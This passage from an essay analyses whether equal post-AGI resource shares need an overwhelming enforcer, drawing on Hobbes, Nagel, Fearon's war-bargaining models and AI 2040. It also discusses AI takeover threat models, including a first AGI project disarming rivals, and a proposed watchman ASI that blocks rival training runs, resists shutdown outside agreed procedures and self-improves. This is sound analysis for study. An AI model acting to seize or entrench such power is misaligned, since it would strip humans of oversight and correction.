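# Whether guaranteeing equal resource shares after AGI requires an overwhelmingly powerful enforcer

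## What an equal-share guarantee promises and what enforcing it involves

Some proposals for the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can do, would give every person an equal claim on the world's resources, whatever wealth or power they held before. One such proposal is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast. *AI 2040* calls for an international deal to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or human organisation, until 2040, and for spreading power across more companies and countries in the meantime (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors put the chance that something like this happens at 5–20%, according to the notes that Rodriguez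 and Cox (2026) published with a podcast interview of Kokotajlo.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved the equal division of galaxies to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because it feared policymakers in Washington would find the subject too strange. Denkenberger, a commenter on Charlie_Guthmann's *In Defense of ASI Socialism* (2026), summarizes the idea as giving everyone an equal slice of the "lightcone" (the part of the universe people could ever reach), which they could sell. By Denkenberger's extremely rough estimate, each person would get a galaxy, a star in the Milky Way, and an Earth-sized piece of a future swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

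Enforcing equal shares would require someone to stop an actor with far better AI systems from taking the stars that belong to everyone else. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), the supplement suggests one possible enforcer, a superintelligent "nightwatchman" aboard every colonising probe.

### What there is to share

A society could divide other things besides space. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, sorts the main proposals for redistribution by how much control they give citizens over capital, meaning the firms, machines and buildings that would earn most of the income once AI does the work. Philanthropy gives them none, since the owners of robots only hand over money. Under a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and citizens influence firms only through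 the politicians they elect. A sovereign wealth fund gives them slightly more control. The state owns shares, so it can govern firms as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever the firms move. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly.

Trammell and Ho take the principle furthest with "kill switches", devices that would let each citizen direct, shut down or even destroy a particular piece of valuable equipment. They also list universal basic services, such as free food and housing, though the argument there is mostly about whether people should receive goods or money.

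Computing power is another resource that could be shared equally. Besides the space claims, *AI 2040* includes a citizen's dividend pegged to computing power, so in Alexander's account the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A share of the processors themselves would give a person more than income, because the people who can spend the most on running AI systems will have the greatest cognitive abilities at their disposal, according to *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

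Whether citizens are promised cash or hold shares matters to an enforcer because it determines what counts as a breach. A government that has promised cash breaks its promise by not paying, and citizens must then find a way to make it pay. Once citizens hold shares, someone has to take the shares away from them. A citizen with a working kill switch can retaliate without help. Trammell and Ho set aside how a state would raise the revenue after AGI, though raising it is much of an enforcer's work.

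### Equal shares against bargaining

The alternative to an equal-share baseline is power-weighted bargaining, in which the parties divide resources in proportion to what each could take or withhold. Present wealth is only one kind of power, but it gives a sense of how much the two divisions could differ. The web page *if stars were given out today* divides the stars of the Milky Way by current net worth. People with more than $1 million get 400 stars each on average, and people with less than $10,000 get 0.16. An equal split would give each person about 12, based on the same figures. About 82% of people would get more under the equal split. The other 18%, who now own 87% of all wealth, would get less, and they are also the people best placed to break an equal-share rule. Bargaining after AGI could be harsher than a division by wealth, because people whose work nobody needs have very little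 to withhold.

### Three strengths of guarantee

Proposals that sound alike can promise different things. A *protected starting share* gives everyone the same allotment once. Afterwards the enforcer stops theft and fraud but lets people invest, gamble or sell. The space claims in *AI 2040* would work this way. A *guaranteed minimum* keeps everyone above a set level but doesn't limit inequality beyond that, which is roughly how the citizen's dividend works. Under *maintained equality*, the enforcer keeps correcting the distribution so that people still hold equal amounts decades later.

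An example of Alexander's shows how quickly unequal growth can break one of these promises while the others hold. If the United States grows by 150% a year and China by 100%, America is nine times bigger after ten years. If the two are claimants who began with identical shares, nobody has breached a guarantee of starting shares. A floor probably holds as well, because the slower claimant is about a thousand times richer than at the start. Maintained equality fails in the first year. To restore it then, the enforcer must transfer 10% of the faster claimant's holdings to the slower one. If the enforcer waits ten years, it must transfer about 45%, from a party that can now put up nine times as much resistance as the other.

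Maintained equality therefore demands the most of an enforcer, which has to know what everybody holds at all times and keep taking resources from whoever is doing best. To fund a floor, the enforcer needs only enough tax, and to protect starting shares, it needs only to recognise and stop a seizure. But protecting starting shares could end up needing the stronger enforcer. It takes little work in an ordinary year, but the enforcer may one day face an owner far stronger than everyone else, whereas an enforcer that corrects holdings every year never lets such an owner appear. *AI 2040* deals with part of this problem by having nations cap growth at one doubling a year, as Rodriguez and Cox's notes describe.

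Charlie_Guthmann's own proposal is an extreme form of maintained equality. Just before superintelligence arrives, the state would take long-term control of capital from all humans, then cede control to a superintelligent system with an "equal distribution constitution". One reader said this sounded like "enlightened despotism by an incontestable ruler".

### Why AGI makes the question pressing

Rulers have needed ordinary people to work, pay taxes and fight, so people could put pressure on them by refusing. AI could replace all three contributions, since machines that do the work also produce the revenue and can operate weapons.

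Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AGI would remove the incentive for governments and companies everywhere to invest in regular people. They compare this to states rich in oil or minerals, which can neglect their citizens because the money does not come from taxing anyone's work. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, claims in *How to Make the Future Better* that even democratic countries could well become autocratic once they no longer need human labour economically or militarily. Trammell and Ho make a historical version of the argument, that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution perhaps in part because elites then had reason to want literate workers in cities, who find it easier to organise. In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans still have paid jobs by 2036–37, so an equal-share rule there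 would have to survive with almost nobody able to strike.

Trammell and Ho also think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country already pays large sums to people whose labour it does not value highly, above all the elderly. They argue that mutual punishment keeps these transfers stable. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes fund the courts that make him pay, and each of them keeps paying because the rest would do the same to any other cheat. The elderly are good evidence that states can support people who do not work, but weaker evidence about a world where hardly anyone works, because today's pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves.

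Some oil-rich places share their wealth, which weakens the comparison with oil states. Norway spends proceeds from its oil fund on public services, and Alaska pays dividends to its residents. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, so its case supports only the narrower hope that institutions built beforehand can outlast a change in where the money comes from. Salib (2026) argues more generally in *Liberalism Forever* that writers who foresee a lasting loss of power for ordinary people underrate the institutional forces that have carried liberal societies past earlier predictions of crisis, and that the standard arguments for markets and democracy largely survive transformative AI.

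Even if Salib is right about existing democracies, the question remains what would uphold the guarantee in places and periods where democratic institutions fail.

### What an enforcer has to do

An enforcer is whoever detects breaches of the baseline and stops, reverses or punishes them. It must first decide who counts as a claimant, which is hard when some claimants can copy themselves.

Suppose ten claimants hold 10 shares each out of 100. One of them, perhaps a digital person, makes 90 copies of itself. If each copy counts as a claimant, there are now 100 claimants, and the copier and its copies hold 91 of the 100 shares. Each of the other nine has gone from 10 shares to 1, although nobody has stolen anything. Nine copies would have been enough for a majority, since the copier and its copies would then have 10 of 19 claims.

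The enforcer could treat the copier and all its copies as a single claimant. But if the copies are people, each would have to live on about 0.11 of a share while every other claimant keeps 10. The enforcer could instead stop registering claimants on a fixed date, but then children born later would own only what others chose to give them. Each of these rules could be called "equal", and a party that can reproduce easily gains or loses enormously depending on which is chosen. States have faced a mild form of this problem. According to a Foresight Institute summary of a discussion on space law, an international conference divided up the radio spectrum by giving each entity one slot. Small nations received large amounts of bandwidth, which they could then sell, so equality between states produced great inequality between people.

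Enforcing equal shares also requires measuring them. Two stars of the same mass differ in value if one takes thousands of years longer to reach, and two identical stocks of chips differ in strength if one owner has better software. Some holdings will stay hidden. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project estimates that the American and Chinese governments, working together, could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. In a world of eight billion people, the missing 1.5% equals the fair shares of about 120 million, and one person might hold all of it.

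Detecting breaches is harder than taking an inventory, because an actor can spend years preparing a seizure without taking anything. The AI Futures Project estimates that a government that hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. An enforcer that missed the chips would therefore have about that long to notice what the government was doing with them. Monitoring would have to go further in space, where Forethought thinks it plausible that it would need to cover every large industrial facility in each star system.

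Once the enforcer finds a breach, it must arrive in time and with enough force to stop or undo it. Forethought gives an extreme case in which an aggressor conquers a galaxy and its neighbours may not hear of it for millions of years. By then, each may prefer to strengthen its own defences rather than spend resources on a war. Punishment is of little use there, so the enforcer has to prevent the seizure. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could make that lead permanent by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. There may then be nobody left who can reverse the breach.

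The enforcer must also resist capture by people or AI systems that would use its powers for their own ends. The better it does its other jobs, the more attractive it is to capture. It keeps the register of who is entitled to a share, knows what everyone owns and can overpower anyone who cheats, so a faction that controlled it would need no other weapon. Forethought's researchers say that nobody should trust any present government with such surveillance, because tools for finding terrorists can also be used to find dissidents.

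### What a singleton is

Discussions of who could enforce such a guarantee often use the term "singleton", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. One reason Bostrom gives for wanting a singleton is to avoid extreme inequality, since one set up before a decisive technology arrived could share the benefits more fairly than whichever state or elite group first gained that technology.

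Bostrom defines a singleton by how decisions are structured, which leaves open who makes them. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else can threaten. He also includes a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents have adopted the code and can watch one another well enough, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. Such a world has no ruler, but it is a singleton if the code coordinates behaviour tightly enough. A world government is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within its reach.

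"Singleton" and "dominant AI" are therefore different answers to the question of who enforces equal shares. If equal shares need a singleton, the world must be able to act as one on this matter. That may require a dominant enforcer, strong enough to defeat any coalition of those it governs, or many actors who watch and sanction one another may be enough. An equal split could even hold with no outside enforcer, provided that every party, and every group of parties acting together, does better by keeping it than by breaking it.

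It is unclear whether *AI 2040* describes a singleton in Bostrom's sense. In Alexander's account, governments hand AI systems the "sovereignty layer" in about 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, meaning that they reliably want what people want them to want. Elected and unelected leaders still make policy, but if one of them attempts a coup and orders a nuclear launch, an AI that controls the missiles refuses. A single system with that veto over every arsenal on Earth would come close to a singleton. Alexander expects something looser, in which each country or company gives its own AIs its own values and the AIs bargain with one another over conflicts. That would be a singleton only if the bargains bound all of them as firmly as a common government would.

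## The case that only a dominant enforcer would suffice

### Equality without a sovereign

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that agreements need an enforcer. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in *Leviathan* (1651). He had in mind bargains in which one side must deliver first. That side has no assurance that the other will follow, so a sensible person refuses to go first, and the bargain fails even though both sides wanted it. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign, a ruler or assembly with enough force to make breaking a covenant worse than keeping it.

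Hobbes assumed that people were roughly equal in power, since even the weakest could kill the strongest by stealth or by joining with others. Everybody therefore had reason to fear everybody else and to accept a common ruler. AGI could remove that reason for the strongest party. Someone with a large and loyal robot army would have little to fear from neighbours without one, and would give up a lot by accepting a ruler. Anyone applying Hobbes's argument to the world after AGI therefore has to explain how the enforcer comes to exist before one party gains such an advantage.

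The American philosopher Thomas Nagel applied Hobbes's point to the distribution of wealth in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). He argues that however much people care about justice, they cannot achieve it individually, because each needs to know that the rest will comply, and only a sovereign can give that assurance. He also argues that citizens owe each other something like equality because they live under the same coercive rules, which the state imposes on them and makes in their name. In his view, people who share no state owe each other much less. They must relieve extreme suffering and respect basic rights, and beyond that they may bargain.

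On Nagel's view, shares in a world without a common sovereign would depend on bargaining power, subject to a humanitarian minimum, and nobody above that minimum could call it unjust to get less than an equal share. He also expects strong, often unjust institutions to appear first and to become legitimate only later, as the people under them win fair treatment. This sequence is worrying for equal shares after AGI, because past subjects won fair treatment partly by withholding work, taxes and military service, and AGI may weaken that leverage.

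Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel (2006), in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (roughly, "Outside the state, no justice?"), replied that Nagel overlooks the possibilities between a world state and charity. They distinguish the strong claim that people who share no state owe each other only humanitarian aid from the weaker claim that only the demand for equality depends on a state. Against the strong claim, they argue that bodies such as the International Labour Organization and the World Trade Organization already make rules that people cannot easily escape, and that people living under these rules can claim more than humanitarian aid, for example that rule-makers take their interests into account.

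This is a good reply to Nagel, but it does little to support equal shares. Having one's interests taken into account is much less than having an equal share, and a holder of the weaker claim can accept the whole reply and still think that equality requires a state. The World Trade Organization also depends on a balance of strength. Members comply with its rulings partly because other members may retaliate with tariffs, which would do little harm to a country whose machines made everything it wanted.

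Another objection concerns what kind of enforcer would satisfy Nagel. In the notes for Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018), a student and a professor wonder whether his argument makes the case for equality weaker under a monarchy than in a democracy, since a king's subjects are less responsible for the rules. That would be perverse, and a machine enforcer would make the problem worse. A superintelligent system that nobody chose might enforce equal shares perfectly, but the people under it would not have made its rules. On Nagel's account, they would not owe one another the equality it enforced.

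Cosmopolitans avoid the problem by holding that every person owes egalitarian justice to every other person. *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* describes them as believing that borders matter only for putting justice into practice. A cosmopolitan can reject Nagel's whole account of what people owe each other and still agree with Hobbes that nobody will receive what they are owed without a coercive power to enforce it. The case for a dominant enforcer depends only on this claim about enforcement.

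### Paper claims after superintelligence

Under the space rules of *AI 2040*, owning a galaxy means having an entry in a register. An entry for a house is worth something today because a court will recognise it, the police will enforce the court's order, and nobody in the house can defeat the police. If someone controlled a system that could defeat the police, the courts and the army together, entries in the register would hold only if that person chose to respect them. This is the reasoning behind the claim that property rights will not survive superintelligence.

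*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on rivalry between states, applies the same reasoning to treaties. Once a country has a decisive strategic advantage, the rest of the world by definition cannot constrain it, and so cannot hold it to promises it made while it was weaker. According to the essay, a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain such an advantage, perhaps by outgrowing everyone else or by undermining other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

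Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as closer to work in progress, sketches how the first project to build AGI might use its lead. It might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and take control of space resources while blocking everyone else. The project would then hand power back only if it chose to. The later section "How far ahead one actor could get" covers estimates that bear on whether a real lead would be large enough for this.

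Owners could also lose out without being robbed. If AI systems are allowed to own property, they will be the best investors and could end up with most of the world's capital without violating anyone's property rights. If they aren't allowed to, human owners will depend on them to manage and defend holdings that the owners no longer understand. People with wealth but no power to defend it have often lost it. Idi Amin expelled Uganda's Asian minority in 1972, and his government handed out the businesses they left behind.

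A decent argument on the other side is that superintelligence may arrive inside institutions that already exist. A company writes down that its AI should serve users, obey the law and defer to a board. An executive who wanted the AI to obey him alone would have to get that change past the safety staff, the shareholders and the government, any of whom might stop him. If the training works, the system will keep treating property deeds as binding. The people in charge are also mostly rich and have no wish to abolish property.

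This makes a sudden end to property less likely than the argument from strength alone implies. It is less reassuring about equal shares, because rich insiders have a reason to protect their own holdings but no similar reason to protect the claims of eight billion strangers to other galaxies. All of this also depends on training that makes the AI follow its instructions in situations its makers never tested. Paper claims therefore seem likely to survive for as long as the strongest party wants them to, which could be a long time.

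### When a split holds unaided

A strong party may want to keep a bargain simply because it would lose too much by breaking it. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives a way to calculate how large that loss must be. Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given that war destroys things both sides could have shared. In his example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each ($50 on average, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

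The same reasoning applies to two blocs that divide the world's output every year. Suppose total output is 1 a year, forever. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a unit of output next year. Let *p* be a bloc's chance of winning a war, after which the winner takes all the output every year. Let *c* be that bloc's one-time loss from fighting, in the same units.

A bloc that receives a share *s* every year has a stream worth *s*/(1 − *d*). If it fights instead, it can expect *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. Peace is at least as good as war when the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives the condition:

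*s* ≥ *p* − (1 − *d*)*c*

The term (1 − *d*)*c* converts the loss from war into an equivalent yearly loss. With *d* = 0.9, the whole stream of output is worth 10 today. If *c* = 2, each bloc that fights loses the equivalent of two years of world output, or 0.2 a year.

Equal halves then hold as long as neither bloc's chance of winning is above 0.7, since 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. Even a bloc that would win a war seven times out of ten has no reason to start one. But at *p* = 0.95 the stronger bloc will not accept a share below 0.75.

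The two blocs can still make a peaceful deal, because the weaker one would expect to lose a war badly and so should accept a quarter of the resources or even less. Fearon shows that such a deal always exists under his basic assumptions, but its terms depend on the balance of power, so an advantage this large rules out a peace with equal shares.

Fearon also describes a case in which no division holds, even between equals. Two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than have a shootout, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone, and repeated dealings do not help, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. In the sums above, suppose two equal blocs each win with probability 0.75 if they strike first and 0.25 if the other does. Each then needs at least 0.55 of output to refrain from striking, so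 no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage this extreme has often caused wars. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in attacking first did not reason this way. He thinks first-strike advantages matter more because they leave fewer agreements that would hold.

### When one side is about to pull ahead

An equal split is harder to maintain when everyone can see that the balance of power is about to change. Suppose two blocs are evenly matched this year, but one is about to finish a much better AI system that will raise its chance of winning a war to 0.95 from next year on. An equal split would hold if the balance stayed as it is today, but next year the leader will insist on 0.75 of the resources.

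The rival can work this out in advance. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 5, but it loses 2 in the fighting, leaving 3. If it takes half of output this year and a quarter in every later year, it gets 0.5 plus 2.25, or 2.75. So it attacks, and each bloc can expect 3, when equal halves forever would have given each 5. The leader would gladly promise to keep sharing equally, but nothing would make it keep that promise next year, and both sides know it.

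Fearon calls this a commitment problem. It can lead to war even when nobody has misjudged anyone's strength or is unusually greedy. In his account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He gives the example of 1914, when German leaders were willing to risk a general war partly because Russia's military power was growing. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria would have had no way to make a stronger Russia keep that promise.

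With *c* = 2, the leader can avoid war by giving the rival 0.75 of this year's output. That raises the rival's total to 3, so the rival no longer gains by attacking. The leader still gets 7, compared with an expected 3 from war. This stops working once the cost of fighting drops below about 1.87. At *c* = 1, no split of this year's output can avert war. The leader will demand 0.85 next year, so even if the rival took *all* of this year's output, it would end up with 2.35, against 4 from fighting now.

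These calculations make peace easier to reach than Fearon's own model does, because in his model the rising state makes the demands and, once strong, takes as much as its rival will tolerate. At *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 2, the rival would tolerate getting nothing, because fighting would leave it even worse off. Peace would then give the rival at most one good year, worth 1, so an early gift could not avert war at either value of *c*. In Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the declining side makes the offers, as in the calculations above, so it concedes only what the rising side could win by fighting. Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could win by fighting rises by more than both sides together save by not fighting. That rise, in today's terms, is 3.65 against a saving of 2 at *c* = 1, and 3.75 against a saving of 4 at *c* = 2, so the condition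 for breakdown is met only at *c* = 1.

Speed therefore matters as much as the size of the eventual lead. If the leader's chance rose by 0.05 a year, it would take nine years to go from 0.5 to 0.95, and a peaceful deal would exist even at *c* = 1. In one such deal, which is also unequal, the rival takes nearly all the output in the first few years and gradually less afterwards. A jump within a single year leaves no time for such transfers.

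The leader could make its promise believable by giving up some of its coming advantage. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which reduced the temptation to attack. In the case above with *c* = 1, if the rival could check that the leader had kept its future chance of winning down to about 0.77, the leader would do better to accept that limit than to face an attack now. An AI project could try something similar by sharing chips or trained models. Forethought suggests that rivals might get the models anyway, by threatening war or by withholding components needed to make chips.

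The essay on competition over advanced AI proposes lie detectors so that leaders could prove they meant to keep a treaty. These would only partly help, because Fearon's problem arises even when everybody is sincere. A leader may honestly intend to share and still face a different choice next year. The essay also suggests an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others, which is more promising because it would lower the leader's real chance of winning.

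### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 0.7 comes from a very simple model. The table shows the highest chance of winning at which a bloc would still accept half, with one part of the model changed at a time.

| Change to the sums | Halves hold while *p* is at most |
|---|---|
| None (*d* = 0.9, *c* = 2) | 0.70 |
| Fighting costs 1 instead of 2 | 0.60 |
| Blocs are more patient (*d* = 0.99) | 0.52 |
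| Output grows by 5% a year | 0.61 |
| Output grows by 12% a year or more | 0.50 |
| The loser of a war keeps 30% of output | 1.00 |
| A share's value rises with its square root | 0.91 |
| A share's value rises with its square | 0.45 |

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the loser kept 30% of output, even a bloc that was certain to win would get only 0.7 from war, less the yearly charge of 0.2. That leaves 0.5, no more than its equal share, so an equal split would always hold. In many past wars, the loser kept most of its territory. But a winner that could disarm its enemy completely and run the economy without the enemy's people would have less reason to stop short of taking everything.

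Assuming constant output makes equal shares look safer than they would be, because growth enlarges the prize while the losses from war stay the same. At 12% a year, output grows faster than discounting shrinks it, so the prize has no upper limit, and no one-time loss can deter a bloc with a better than even chance of winning. *AI 2040* would allow growth of 100% a year. But a war would probably destroy factories and computers that would otherwise have multiplied, so its losses would grow too. Powell assumes that war permanently destroys a fixed fraction of everything, which means that patience and growth no longer affect the result. For equal shares to hold when one bloc has a 95% chance of winning (*p* = 0.95), that fraction would have to be about 47%.

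The figure of 0.75 for the bloc at *p* = 0.95 assumes that twice the resources are worth twice as much. If each extra star matters less than the one before, a guaranteed half becomes more attractive relative to a gamble on everything, and under the square-root rule the same bloc would settle for 0.56. Blocs whose wants can be fully satisfied would be even more willing to settle, as "Equal shares that nobody has to enforce" discusses. For a leader who values supremacy, each extra star matters more than the one before, and under the square rule even two evenly matched blocs would reject equal halves. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and thinks few have existed, with Hitler as a possible example. A permanent guarantee would still have to hold against those few.

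In these sums, the blocs also agree on each side's chance of winning. If each believed its own chance was 0.8, each would insist on at least 0.6 of the resources, and no division could satisfy both. AI makes such disagreements more likely, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but not the software running in it. The sums also treat each bloc as a single person who bears all the losses from war, but leaders often bear only some of them. Powell shows that a ruling faction may prefer war to a good settlement if winning would help it stay in power at home. Robot soldiers would further reduce the political risk of war for leaders.

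### What a dominant enforcer changes

If an enforcer sided against whichever bloc broke an equal split, it might cut the stronger bloc's chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.1. Fighting would then be worth 1 − 2 = −1 to that bloc, so it would keep its half. The leader couldn't commit to an equal split by itself, but with the enforcer, the bloc that was about to fall behind could count on half of output in every future year, worth 5, and would have no reason to strike first.

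A dominant enforcer could also save both sides the cost of arming. Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack year after year costs more than trying to remove the threat. In the calculation above, two evenly matched blocs would prefer to fight if each had to spend more than 20% of world output, or 40% of its own share, on weapons every year.

The enforcer has to stop breaches, because punishing only failed ones would deter very little. A bloc with a 0.95 chance of success would face punishment one time in twenty, so deterring it that way would require a loss five times the value of all the world's future output. The strongest version of the case therefore requires overwhelming force. To keep that advantage, the enforcer must either grow as fast as the strongest claimant or limit how fast claimants grow.

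Still, these calculations alone don't make the case for a dominant enforcer. An enforcer that strong could make any division hold, so whether shares are equal depends entirely on what it wants. A bloc with a 0.1 chance of winning would submit to a tenth of output, or to nothing. If the enforcer wanted resources as the blocs do, the condition derived above would apply to it too, and with *p* close to 1 it would demand at least 0.8 of everything. So the case needs an enforcer that doesn't want the resources for itself, or one that somebody else can restrain.

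The argument also doesn't show that one actor must hold the force. To make an equal split hold, an enforcer only has to lower the stronger bloc's chance of winning from 0.95 to 0.7, and the effect on the bloc is the same whether one army or several do this. Fearon's sheriff has to be able to stop either gunslinger, but not the whole town at once. Hobbes himself wrote that the number of people needed for security depends on how strong the enemy is. A coalition of the other claimants might be enough, a possibility covered in "Enforcement shared among many actors". But Bostrom argues that some coordination problems, including a wasteful race to colonise space, may be impossible for many independent powers to solve.

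A single dominant enforcer is necessary in one situation, when one bloc could beat all the others combined nineteen times out of twenty. The others would have no more force to add, so only something stronger than that bloc could hold it to an equal share. They would have had to build it before the bloc pulled ahead.

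## A dominant AI with a narrow mandate

Some writers propose a superintelligent system strong enough to defeat anyone, even a bloc that could beat all the others combined, but allowed to use that strength only to prevent a short list of harms. Such a system is usually called a night-watchman AI, a name taken from a theory about how much a state may do. Its limits would resemble those on police in a free country, who can overpower almost any citizen but may not tell him whom to marry or what to buy.

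### Nozick's minimal state

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the most extensive state anyone can justify is a minimal or "night-watchman" state, which protects all its citizens against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts, and does little else.

Nozick imagines a place without a government, where people pay private agencies to protect them. How well an agency can protect its customers depends on how strong its rivals are, so customers leave weak agencies for strong ones. This makes the strong agencies stronger, until a single agency dominates the territory. It then stops outsiders from using force against its clients in ways it considers unreliable. *Minimal State*, an article on the argument, explains that Nozick thinks the agency must then extend its protection to everyone in the territory. The agency then becomes a minimal state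 without anyone having intended to create one.

Protection by AI systems could concentrate in the same way, since the second-best defensive system may be of little use against an attacker who has the best one. The owners of the losing systems would then have a complaint that Nozick doesn't answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that he never says what the dominant agency owes to a reliable rival that it shuts down because the rival hasn't yet proved its reliability. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, goes much further and argues that Nozick's justification fails at every step. If Warren is right, a protector isn't entitled to a monopoly just because it became dominant through voluntary purchases, and a night-watchman AI would need some other source of authority,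 such as a treaty.

Nozick would have opposed most equal-share proposals, since he thought taxing people's earnings was "on a par with forced labor". Anyone who uses his watchman to protect equal shares keeps his limits on force but drops his objection to redistribution. He also thought a minimal state would be the least tempting one to take over, because it has few favours to hand out. A machine able to defeat every army would be tempting for other reasons, which "The danger of an enforcer nobody can check" discusses.

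### Neyman's night watchman

Eric Neyman, who works on AI alignment, proposes building such a machine in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The proposal is meant for a situation in which the United States and China are racing, people expect superintelligence within a year or two, and developers have basically worked out how to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend.

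He thinks the world would still be dangerous. If many groups had powerful AI, a small one could carry out a major biological attack. If only a few had it, a country that was falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain a decisive strategic advantage. So a leading country, or a coalition of leading countries, would build a superintelligent system whose only job is to keep the peace.

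The watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large biological attacks, and leave ordinary murders to national police forces. In Neyman's example, Russia prepares to invade Poland. The watchman tells Russia that the invasion will fail because the watchman is far stronger. If Russia invades anyway, the watchman destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

It would also have to protect its own position by blocking any training run that might produce a comparable system, or by inspecting the run closely enough to be sure the new system wouldn't interfere. Nobody could switch it off or change its goals except by procedures the founders had agreed on in advance. Since countries will still want better AI, the watchman would keep improving itself, which would raise the level of capability that others could safely reach. Neyman suggests it might earn the resources for this by taking part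 in the world economy.

This last duty could become large. If the economy doubles every year, as *AI 2040* would allow, a watchman that has to stay ahead of the strongest claimant needs resources that grow about as fast. Even with a narrow mandate, it might need more than a small share of the world's output.

Neyman's watchman would also stop countries from claiming space too early. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England gave the other powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He would call that treaty illegitimate today, because the signatories did not speak for people born later and had no idea how much they were giving up. If Singapore now bought a large part of the reachable universe for money or minerals and sent out probes, the watchman should turn the probes back.

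One reader thinks this ban is unnecessary because other countries would by now ignore England's claim. Other countries did largely ignore the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided the newly discovered lands between themselves in 1494, but Spain and Portugal couldn't keep everyone else out. A country whose machines had already occupied a star system might be able to keep others out, and then it would matter very little what they thought of its claim.

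Neyman has no detailed account of how space should later open up to claims, so his watchman would keep equal shares possible rather than enforce them. It would stop anyone from taking most of space before people had settled on a rule for dividing it.

### Agreeing on the mandate and changing it

Neyman proposes that the major powers adopt the watchman by first negotiating a written specification of its duties, like the documents AI companies write to describe how their models should behave. They would then open up the training process so that each power could check that the system had learned the specification and that nobody had planted a backdoor, meaning a hidden way to control it. Neyman isn't sure that this much openness is achievable, but he thinks it's reasonable to hope for something about half as good.

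For cases that the specification leaves unclear, he considers a body like a court, made up of people, AI systems or both. The watchman could also predict what a chosen panel would agree on, or work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their power. If it used that last method to settle a dispute over space, it would impose the kind of power-weighted division that an equal-share baseline is supposed to replace.

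Similarly, in *AI 2040*, a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decides which AI training practices are unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that agreements between peers normally limit the use of brute force, and that countries would be reluctant to sign one that merely helped strong countries use force in a well-informed way.

Changing the watchman's duties, or retiring it, would require a consensus of the major powers. Neyman doesn't want the specification to name those powers, since the United States and China may not matter much in a hundred years. A consensus rule gives each major power a veto, so any one of them could stop the others from removing equal shares if the founders wrote them into the specification, or from adding them later if the founders left them out.

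He also describes versions that divide the work among several systems. Separate systems could handle biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy. Or one system could decide what to do, another could check that the decision falls within the mandate, and a third could carry it out. Dividing the work adds a check on each use of force, but the systems together would still have to be stronger than everyone else.

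If the United States and China couldn't trust a single AI watchman, each could build its own. The Chinese watchman might oversee America and its allies, while the American one oversaw everybody else. Neyman points out that the American watchman might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan, and the Chinese watchman might try to stop the American one from intervening. Two watchmen that can block each other are no longer a dominant enforcer. The section "Enforcement shared among many actors" covers rival AI systems that check one another.

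### Why distance rules out punishment

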